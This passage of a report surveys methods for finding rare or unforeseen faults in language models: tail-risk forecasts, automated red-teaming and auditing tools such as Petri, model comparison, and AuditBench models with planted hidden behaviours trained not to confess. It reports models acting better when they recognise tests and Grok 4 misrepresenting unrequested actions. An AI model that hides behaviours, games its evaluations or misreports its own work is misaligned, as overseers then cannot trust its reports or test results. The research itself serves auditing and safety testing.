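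A simplified example uses only the first and tenth of the ten points. Suppose the tenth-riskiest question gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the riskiest once in 1,000. Moving from the top 1 in 100 questions to the top 1 in 1,000 then cuts −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold step does the same, two more steps cut it to 5.2 and then 3.9, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries, although no question in the test did so more than once in 1,000.

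### How accurate the forecasts are

The team tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote up to 100,000 questions about each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. 72% of them were within a factor of ten, but a minority were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false reassurance, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one.

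The team's forecasts of what share of questions would exceed a given level of risk were more accurate, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. In both experiments, the researchers saved computing time by measuring the probability of specific wording, such as one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any question would succeed on more than half of tries.

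Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the use of a fixed sentence and instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model to make it more likely to misbehave, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one, much as auditors weight what they find by its chance of being selected. This matched the results of plain repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

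Their experiments also show that taking one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. The open model Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the team took one answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an innocent-looking rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from less than 1 in a million to 19%.

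Angell and colleagues then tested whether such estimates could predict the worst results on questions they had not yet examined. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to make predictions about the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the 70% was only 2.3 times as large as the 30%. The team also divided the rewordings at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both groups.

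*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to estimate the probabilities used in such forecasts, and suggests that it could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also works on these probabilities. Plain sampling needs far too many tests when failures are rare, so it concentrates sampling on the questions a model tends to fail, then corrects the estimate for that selection.

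None of this shows that the forecasts hold at the scale of a popular chatbot. Jones and colleagues predicted results for sets at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion would mean extending a line based on ten points a thousand times further than they did. They expect that to work, but checking it would require generating the billion questions.

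The method also works poorly for small domains. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including any about reptile medicine. The ten riskiest questions would almost certainly come from other subjects, and a line fitted to them can't be used to predict a sudden jump in risk in a subject none of them covers.

### The questions sampled and the faults recognised

Results from all these methods apply only to the questions they sample from. Kaur points out that a clean result on test questions puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless someone can show that the two sets of questions are alike. On one measure, prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real users' queries. This is partly by design, since both benchmarks collect harmful requests, which most users don't make. On other measures, the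 two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the users' queries, so running both does not make up for their difference from real use.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of some rare behaviours, such as extremely long answers, with as few as 200 tests. But it generates its prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and the results vary substantially depending on which model is used. The paper therefore describes the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

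Even a test that uses real users' questions may mispredict a model's behaviour if it differs from the product in other ways. Williams and colleagues tried to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour before release by having it continue conversations that users had begun with an earlier model. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of the error to differences between its test setup and the live product. Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave better than usual when they do. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests.

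The methods also count only the faults that the scorer recognises. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this explicit by defining reliability relative to a pattern of use, a definition of failure and a way of scoring answers. Medical researchers face the same problem. When a study reports that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

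If the scorer recognises only a share s of the faults, the chance of missing them all rises from (1 − q)ⁿ in the first formula to (1 − qs)ⁿ. Suppose the tester who asks 60 questions about reptile medicine sends the answers to a dog and cat vet who would spot only one in ten wrong answers. The chance of finding an error drops from 95% to 26%, and the tester would need to ask about 600 questions to bring it back to 95%. If the scorer can't recognise any of the errors, s is zero, and the result will be clean however many questions the tester asks.

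## Can automated search find behaviours that nobody has named?

A language model can write test questions, put them to another model and mark the answers, often for a few cents per test. It can run far more tests than people have time to write, including tests on subjects nobody would have chosen. Whether it reaches those subjects depends largely on how much a person has to specify first. Some methods need a description of the behaviour to look for, while others need only a set of questions and a second model for comparison.

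### Searching for a behaviour that someone has described

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattery. A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, acts them out with the target model, and rates how strongly each response shows it. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which adds search techniques to Bloom, uses 100 scenarios for each behaviour and converts the ratings, which run from 0 to 10, into a percentage.

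Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that builds similar tests. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A researcher who had heard about the chameleon could describe the habit of borrowing doses from other species and have such a tool test for it across hundreds of drugs, but the tool would not help anyone discover the habit.

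Other researchers train a model, called an investigator, to find questions that bring out a described behaviour. The investigators in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) got the target model to hallucinate 85% of the time. They sent only one message per conversation, so they could not find faults that develop over several turns. The paper warns that an investigator may learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes instead of bringing out the behaviour.

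Rare behaviours make this training difficult, because an investigator that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The nonprofit Transluce describes its solution in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. A separate "proposal" model supplies answers that show the behaviour, and software calculates how likely the target is to write them itself. Suppose the target has a one in a billion chance of giving such an answer to one question, and a one in a million chance for another. A few hundred ordinary samples would show no difference between the questions. The calculation shows that the second is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour, so the investigator can learn to write more questions like it.

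Transluce calls the resulting figure the propensity bound. It is a lower limit on how often and how strongly the target shows the behaviour, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce applied the bound to open models, whose probabilities anyone can read.

Investigators are well suited to finding faults that appear only in an unusual combination of circumstances, because they can search for the combination, but somebody still has to describe the fault.

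### Rewarding variety as well as failure

A search rewarded only for finding failures may keep repeating one successful question with small changes. The investigators' training therefore also favours questions unlike those they have already found.

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, searches for varied prompts using a grid set in advance, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It tries to fill every square with the most effective prompt it can find. The grid includes a topic such as reptile medicine only if a person adds it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, object that such methods make existing safety checks more thorough but can't create new kinds of task.

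Searching for broader categories of problem leaves more room to find unexpected behaviours. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models for five kinds of problem, including misinformation, harmful advice and models' false claims about their own actions. One method used access to a model's internals to gradually alter prompts, bringing them closer to eliciting a behaviour. The other wrote and tested prompts in bulk. The team then grouped similar prompts and repeated them to estimate how often each behaviour occurred.

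The resulting catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and over 175,000 conversations. Some patterns are dangerous, but others are merely strange. One model made up a name for the user, and another replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, which a list of harms would probably not have included.

*WeirdChat* covers only behaviours that a single message can bring out. It lists only what the search found, so readers can't easily tell which subjects the search barely touched. Transluce, which published *WeirdChat*, has aimed some of its other large searches at subjects that already get plenty of attention. In one, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental distress and measured 14 behaviours chosen for that subject.

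### Auditing from a written scenario

Testers have to give Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a situation to explore, but not necessarily a specific fault to find. Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The current version also includes Bloom, for testers who want to measure one behaviour in depth.

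A person writes a "seed", a short paragraph describing a scenario. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model then invents a user, writes the target model's background instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. One dimension is whether the target did anything "concerning", so the judge can flag behaviour that the seed didn't mention.

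Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Two auditor models each ran every seed, producing 362 conversations per target. Researchers who read the Grok 4 conversations noticed that the model repeatedly did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented what it had done. A related Anthropic agent, built to look for unspecified problems in Claude 4, found what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drifted towards mystical themes. That finding is good evidence that a broad search can find something no one had thought to test for.

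The choice of seeds still limits what Petri explores. Anthropic encourages seed writers to think broadly and include unlikely situations. It suggests real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues as inspiration, but harm lists come from much the same sources. Anthropic also invites outsiders to contribute seeds, so a reptile vet could submit one about chameleons, but few vets are likely to know that Petri exists.

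An auditor can also fail to give the target an opportunity to misbehave. To make models less likely to recognise its tests, Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which cut signs of recognition by a median of 47% in Claude models. But the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities for misconduct among mundane details, and some targets missed them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had the same problem. One of its scenarios tested what an agent would do with a colleague's login details, but in several runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed them.

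Extra information doesn't reliably help the auditor either. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor code to draw on, and in some cases the auditor then elicited less of the behaviour under study. Giving it records of the target's earlier conversations had no convincing benefit.

### Letting a model invent the tests

The method of Lu and colleagues, automated capability discovery, needs no harm list and no scenario. It starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then runs a loop:

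1. A "scientist" model looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
2. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
3. The "subject" model attempts the tasks several times.
4. The software adds the family to the archive, marked as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

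In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles. Over 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new task families, which software sorted into 25 groups. Each task cost about ten cents. Some failures were surprisingly basic. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o left the word "dog" in the sentence.

The model was still finding new families at the end, when about a fifth of its proposals passed the novelty check. Running the whole process again produced a similar collection. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it also suggests that a second run would miss the same neglected subjects. Ordinary benchmarks also cover many of the groups, such as puzzles, programming, mathematics and law. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar process with instructions that call for a new "domain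 or context", which might spread the tasks more widely.

Lu and colleagues had the results checked by people from an online survey service, who judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on tasks that people found very difficult, and the automatic judge was somewhat too likely to accept wrong answers.

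That leniency matters a great deal for the chameleon dose. If GPT-4o happened to invent a task about reptile painkillers, it would also have to supply the right answer or judge the response. If it had the dose wrong, it would mark its own mistake as correct and record a capability. The survey participants would probably have missed the mistake too.

### Comparing two models

Testers can also look for differences between two models without deciding beforehand what kind to expect. This method, called model diffing, usually compares a model with its previous version or with a copy that has had further training. People still have to choose the questions both models answer.

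In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group the questions by subject and have both models answer them. For each group, a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of how the two models differ. Another model is given that description and answers to fresh questions, with no indication of which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description. The team keeps a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, and applies a statistical correction meant to keep false descriptions to about 5% of those it accepts.

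In one case the researchers changed ten facts inside a small Llama model, including one about Albania's capital. The altered model began mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and routinely described entertainers as political figures. A standard personality test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. Few testers would have thought to check whether changing a fact about a capital city had affected how the model described entertainers.

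The choice of questions mattered a lot in another case, a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of questions about personality and values, the method accepted no differences, which is reassuring about false alarms. On 50 groups of prompts that mostly asked the model to complete statements about particular people and things, the method accepted an average of ten differences, including vaguer answers and more factual errors. Someone who had used only the first set would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

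*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 real questions from chatbot users and found undocumented changes in style. The newer version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. But the method missed a fault in another model, which other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. Only a few of the 1,000 questions could have revealed the assumption, and none of the answers stated it.

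Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing questions from whichever domain a tester cares about, which helps only if the tester has thought of that domain. Developers could find more domains in summaries of their usage records.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internal activity of two models instead of their answers. The software learns a dictionary of activity patterns, some shared by both models and some belonging to only one. It must reconstruct each model's activity from the shared patterns and that model's own, which encourages it to represent real differences as patterns belonging to only one model.

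Without being told which subjects to examine, the software found a pattern in the Chinese model Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the second pattern made Llama assert American superiority. In an artificial test with known differences, the method found more of them than earlier versions did, but also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra detections are worth the false alarms in a safety audit. They also suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though they didn't test this.

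Comparing two models never reveals a fault they share. If the chatbot's previous version gave the same wrong dose for the chameleon, comparing the two versions would not reveal the error.

### How often do searchers find planted behaviours?

To measure how well a search works, researchers can train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether a searcher who doesn't know what it is can find it. Anthropic tried this with the agent that found the "spiritual bliss" state, and it discovered seven of ten planted behaviours. People had to review many suspicious conversations to confirm the finds. A different agent tried to discover a model's hidden goal and succeeded in 13% of runs, often because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. ​

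Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran the largest such test, *AuditBench* (2026). They planted each of 14 behaviours in a Llama model using four combinations of training methods, which produced 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri conversations made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone, at 30.9%, because it followed Petri's suggestions and asked about a third as many questions of its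 own.

| Search | What researchers planted | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's broad red-teaming agent | 10 behaviours | Found 7 | People had to review many conversations |
| Anthropic's investigator agent | One hidden goal | 13% of runs, or 42% with pooled findings | Often fixed on early guesses |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, chat only | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 35.5% of runs | Up to nine wrong guesses in a successful run |
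| The same agent with its best tool | The same | 58.0% of runs | The same |
| Pope and colleagues' comparison | 36 personas | Every run | Limit of about 5% of accepted descriptions |
| Kempf and colleagues' comparison | Two altered models | One of the two | Also reported real side effects of the training |

Pope and colleagues' perfect score comes from an easier test. They instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, which affected its answers on many subjects, and compared it with the unaltered model. A run counted as a success if any of up to 35 accepted descriptions matched the persona. On average, 65% of the question groups produced a match.

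The ten guesses make the *AuditBench* rates look better than they would in practice. If each successful run contained one correct guess, only about 6% of all the guesses would be right even with the best tool. The agent could also rely on every model having something to find. An auditor of a real model would have no such assurance, and would have to check ten plausible guesses that might all be wrong.

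Measuring false alarms properly requires testing models with nothing planted in them, as *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) does. In its method, an auditor questions a second model, the student, which has been trained on the suspect model's output. An auditor who didn't know the planted behaviour could identify it from fewer answers when questioning the student than when questioning the suspect model. But the auditor also raised false alarms, at a rate that depended on the wording of the questions, and most often named a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had used the true behaviour to choose which version of each student to examine.

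Behaviours with a narrow trigger are especially hard to find. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely noticed this when it could only chat with the model. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with weaker training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

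*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can make a hidden behaviour appear without its trigger, which avoids the need to search for the trigger. So far this has worked only in controlled settings, and the paper calls for comparisons with other methods.

These rates may be too low for current auditors, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. They may also be too high for low-salience behaviour, because researchers mostly plant behaviours that safety researchers already worry about, and an AI auditor that has read their work may guess them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than one that develops naturally. None of their 14 behaviours is a single wrong fact in a small profession.

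### Gaikwad's argument about missing entries

Gaikwad argues that automated search has a more basic limitation, because software confined to a list of harms can't detect that one is missing. He accepts that software finds more failures than people do on standard benchmarks, and finds them faster and more cheaply.

Gaikwad's first precedent comes from cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged security systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals almost always exploited badly built systems, setup mistakes and careless staff procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Researchers later showed that attackers could recover a secret key by measuring how long a calculation took or how much current it drew, or could break a system by causing hardware errors. Gaikwad credits these discoveries to people with backgrounds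 in subjects that the field had ruled out.

The second precedent comes from medicine. From 1977 until it changed its guidance in 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so researchers worked out doses on a mostly male population. Gaikwad also cites pulse oximeters that gave misleading readings for Black patients.

These cases show that a careful test can miss problems outside its scope, but they don't show that only outsiders can notice them. The papers on timing and hardware errors appeared at leading cryptography conferences, so their authors knew the field. The drug agency knew it was excluding women, because it had a rule excluding them. That case supports Gaikwad's call for permanent funding and requirements better than it supports his claim about missing entries.

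His multilingual test began with 100 requests. He dropped 25 about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba, and that inability would have looked as safe as a refusal. The remaining 75 requests produced no unsafe answers in English, but their 375 translations produced 35. Of those, 24 came from the 25 requests that included some background text.

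Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large between English and the other languages would arise by chance about once in 800 tries. The evidence is weaker than that, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages and so are not independent. The test also covered only one model, from 2024. It still shows that testing only in English can miss failures in other languages, as other studies have also found.

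It is weak evidence that automation can't find a missing entry, though. Gaikwad thought of trying other languages, but software did the rest of the work. One program translated an existing English list and another marked the answers.

### Does the argument apply to methods without a list?

Gaikwad's claim is nearly true by definition when a search must stay within a list, but capability discovery and model comparison have no such limit. Software found the Llama pattern about American exceptionalism without anyone naming the subject first, although Gaikwad would expect a Western blind spot there. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites another example, an automated method that discovers which topics a model censors without prior knowledge of them. The broad claim that software cannot produce new categories is therefore wrong.

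Automated search narrows this problem but doesn't remove it. Every method searches within some boundary, such as the seeds in Petri, the set of questions in a comparison, or GPT-4o's judgement of what is interesting. A person can widen any of these, but first has to suspect that something lies outside. For example, drawing questions from a list of animal species would cover the chameleon, but somebody would have to think species worth listing.

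Software can also mislabel a new behaviour as a familiar one. One *AuditBench* model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents that read them called it sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. People make this mistake too, and nobody has measured whether they make it less often.

Gaikwad says it would count against his argument if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. A similar test of methods that don't use a list would be even more useful. Local experts and software would examine the same model, and a second group of experts would check both sets of findings. Neither Lu and colleagues nor the teams that compare models have run such a test.

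### Recognising a wrong answer

Even a search aimed at the right behaviour needs a judge that can recognise it. Chowdhury and colleagues gave their judging model detailed yes-or-no questions for each behaviour, but the search soon found responses that met these criteria without showing the behaviour. An early version of the criteria counted advice to apply ice to skin as harmful. People had to read conversations and correct the criteria over several rounds until the judge's verdicts consistently matched their own.

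A fixed rule can also be too narrow to record what happened. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), researchers made an AI agent's calculator return wrong numbers. An automatic detector checked whether the agent repeated the calculation. Often the agent used a different number, sometimes the correct one, without checking or mentioning the problem. This made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events the researchers could classify, and the detector could not record it.

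Both teams could correct their judges because an educated person can tell that ice is usually harmless or that a number has changed. Correcting a judge on the chameleon dose would take a reptile vet. The judging model was probably trained on the same scarce material on reptiles as the chatbot, so it may make the same mistake. A more capable judge would help mainly if it could look up the correct dose.

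Software can sometimes flag such an error without being given the right answer. If two companies' chatbots recommend doses that differ by a factor of ten, at least one is probably wrong, and a reptile vet, whose time is scarce, could check that drug instead of every drug. If both chatbots had taken the dose from the same other reptile species, they would agree, and the software would miss the error.

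## How could testing effort be divided, and who could be made responsible?

Few people can recognise a wrong answer in an obscure subject, so somebody has to decide which domains they test. Leaving some domains untested can be the right decision, and the mathematics of search helps show when it is.

### When it makes sense to test nothing

Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, studied how to divide a limited amount of searching. In the classic problem, an object is hidden in one of several places. If the searcher looks in the right place, the chance of finding it is 1 − exp(−ae), where e is the effort spent there and a is how effective each unit of effort is. Each further unit of effort in the same place therefore raises the chance by less than the one before. Iida (1984) uses this formula with a different reward for each place and a cost for the searcher's time. When the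 reward is large enough, the searcher should continue until the object is found.

The formula can be adapted to testing. Suppose the faults in a domain would do harm V if nobody looked for them, and e tests avert V(1 − exp(−ae)) of it. One more test then averts about Va × exp(−ae). A developer that wants to avert as much harm as possible should run each new test in the domain where that figure is highest. It will end up with the same marginal gain in every domain it tests, and will run no tests in a domain where even the first would avert less than that.

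For example, a developer might have 200 tests to divide among medicine, tax and the repair of old refrigeration plants. V is 1,000 points of harm for medicine and 100 for tax, but it is only 1 for refrigeration because the engineers ignore the chatbot's advice. When a is 0.05, each test averts about 5% of the harm that remains in its domain.

An extra test averts as much harm in medicine as in tax when medicine has ln(10)/0.05, or about 46, more tests than tax. Medicine therefore gets 123 tests and tax gets 77. At that split, one more test in either would avert about 0.1 points of harm. The first test in refrigeration would avert 0.05, so refrigeration gets none.

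This split leaves about 5 of the 1,101 points of harm, whereas dividing the tests equally would leave 39. A first test of refrigeration would be worthwhile only if the developer could afford more than about 230 tests, so cheaper testing means fewer domains are sensible to ignore.

The calculation is manageable even with thousands of domains, though estimating V is much harder. *The Theory of Search* treats the division of effort as a convex programming problem, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

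### What changes when nobody knows the harm

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the engineers follow the chatbot's advice on machines full of ammonia instead of ignoring it. If they do follow it, the harm would be 1,000, the same as in medicine. The expected harm in refrigeration is then 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or 100.9, slightly more than in tax.

| What the developer knows about refrigeration | Tests in medicine | Tests in tax | Tests in refrigeration |
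|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is 1 | 123 | 77 | 0 |
| There is a 1 in 10 chance that the harm is 1,000 | 97 | 51 | 51 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 82 | 36 | 82 |

The middle row adds up to 199 because of rounding. Much less doubt would also change the decision. A first test in refrigeration would be worth more than another in medicine or tax if the chance of serious harm were above about 1 in 880.

The case for testing refrigeration therefore depends on the developer not knowing how much harm there is, and it disappears if the developer learns that the harm is low. Asking a few engineers whether they use the chatbot may take less effort than testing its answers. If the developer knew for certain which case it was in, 155 tests would on average leave no more harm than 200 tests without that knowledge, so it could give up as many as about 45 tests to find out.

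A real developer has many such domains. Suppose there are 1,000, and each has a 1 in 110 chance of being as harmful as medicine and otherwise has a harm of 1. The best split is then about 92 tests for medicine, 46 for tax and 62 for all the small domains together. The developer could pick 62 small domains at random and ask one question in each, but it would miss nearly all the faults in the small domains.

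The example also assumes that tests work equally well in every field. A refrigeration test is less useful if the marker misses some errors, and a specialist who could spot them all might charge more than a generalist.

### Concentrate on catastrophes, or spread the tests?

People who would concentrate on catastrophic risks can argue that V differs between domains by far more than a factor of 1,000. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US Congress proposed in July 2026, reflects this reasoning. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor as calling it "a targeted approach" that covers only a handful of companies.

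Work on the gravest risks is also unfinished. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes evaluations that are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also reports that outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying findings. A developer with this work still to do has a good reason to put off testing obscure subjects such as reptile medicine.

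However, the two kinds of work don't always compete for the same people. A reptile vet can't test for biological weapons, so hiring one reduces only the money available for that work.

A thousand domains with a harm of 1 each add up to as much harm as medicine, which is one argument for spreading the tests. But in the model this doesn't justify testing them, because any one test still averts at most 0.05 points. The combined harm is a better argument for remedies that work in many domains at once, such as training a chatbot to admit when it has no data on a species. In its account of a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, raises the possibility that a developer could closely restrict what a model can do instead of listing what it must not do. For example, a veterinary product could refuse to give a dose for any species missing from its drug handbook.

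Another argument is that the people harmed may have little voice. CSET points out that companies plan red-teaming around their own predictions of how a model will affect the world, which can leave blind spots. A company that estimates V from complaints or lost sales will set it too low for people who rarely complain and spend little. Even an accurate V measures only the total harm. Someone might reasonably give extra weight to harm to Nyanja speakers who have no better source of advice, but that is a moral judgement outside the formula.

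Testing small domains may also reveal general faults early. If the chatbot borrows doses for a hundred species, a test that exposes the fault for one chameleon species could prevent harm to all of them, and V should include all that harm. This is a strong reason to test subjects with scarce data, where such faults may appear first. It is a weaker reason when the faults also appear in popular subjects, because testers would probably find them anyway.

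The case for spending most testing effort on catastrophic risks is strong, but developers could justify spending none on small domains only if they were confident that the harm there is low. They can't be confident of that for subjects they have never considered.

### Reserving tests for a random draw

A developer could set aside a fixed share of its tests, say 10%, for domains drawn at random from lists of professions, languages and species. The developer would pay for these tests, but an outside assessor would draw the domains so that the developer couldn't choose easy ones. People who work in each domain would mark the answers. The assessor agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 could include such a share.

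In the three-domain example, reserving 20 of the 200 tests for refrigeration would let about 2 extra points of harm through if refrigeration turned out to be as harmless as expected. With a 1 in 10 chance of serious harm, reserving those tests would avert about 61 more points on average than testing only medicine and tax. The benefit is smaller when the 20 tests have to cover 1,000 uncertain domains. They would then avert about 10 points, while about 3 more would get through in medicine and tax.

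Finding the markers would be difficult, because 20 draws might require 20 different specialists, each of whom would need time to understand the task. But the developer could use the pooled results to decide whether to raise or lower the 10%.

### Paying for faults in neglected domains

A bounty programme could pay more for a fault in a domain with few earlier reports. Since developers gain little from such reports, the money would probably have to come from a shared fund, which governments could finance through a levy on AI companies. An independent administrator would set the rewards and pass valid reports to the developers.

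Google's experience with its top rewards suggests that skilled bug hunters would respond. Vets are less likely to respond because few of them follow bug bounties, so the administrator would have to advertise in professional journals.

Such a bounty would also be easy to exploit. Someone could split reptile medicine into hundreds of domains, one for each species, and claim the bounty for the first fault in each, using AI to write the reports. The administrator could fix the list of domains in advance and require a published source for every correct answer. Reviewers would still have to check the sources, and a large number of plausible reports could use up the time they were meant to spend on neglected subjects.

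### Publishing what was not tested

Companies make many decisions about testing that outsiders can't see. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes that the office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where companies must make judgement calls. Companies would explain what they chose at each point, and the office could compare their choices.

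One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes OpenAI more likely to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Martino Lena thinks the choice is defensible, but objects that OpenAI's report doesn't distinguish it from a purely technical step.

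Developers could publish which languages and professions they tested, how many questions they used for each, and who marked the answers. This would take little work, because they already have most of the information, and it would help outsiders decide what to examine. The AI Office could set a common format for these disclosures.

But a statement of what a company had not tested, like a coverage figure, would leave out any kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to list. A company might also stay vague if it feared that a claimant could use an admitted gap in court. Requiring an exact account of what the company did test would partly avoid both problems, because readers could work out what it had not tested. The company could give details about weapons to the AI Office in confidence.

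### Funding professional and regional bodies

Kennedy and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" in AI testing. Most people who can run large evaluations work for AI companies. Firms that build applications may lack the means or the will to test them thoroughly, and trust the underlying model instead. Public bodies have mostly not seen testing as their job. Kennedy and colleagues want those bodies to run public red-teaming exercises, which would also help small firms that can't afford their own tests. They argue that most states or regions that develop AI could use this approach.

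Professional bodies could maintain small tests in their own fields. An association of reptile vets, for example, could write 200 questions with sourced answers, keep them private so that developers can't train on them, and put them to each new model. Writing the answers would take many hours, but repeating the test would take little work. A government grant or a levy on developers could cover the cost. Regional bodies could do the same for languages, using local experts such as those who wrote the questions behind *UbuntuGuard*.

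This money would tend to go to people who are already organised. No association represents everyone who might ask for a summary of a long document in two alphabets, and the engineers who maintain old refrigeration plants may not have one either. A body that took money directly from an AI company might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, so it would be better for a public agency to collect and distribute the funds.

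### Protecting outside testers

A vet who asks a chatbot three questions needs little legal protection, but a researcher who sends 30,000 automated prompts, as CrowdStrike did, might break a company's terms of use and fear losing an account or being sued.

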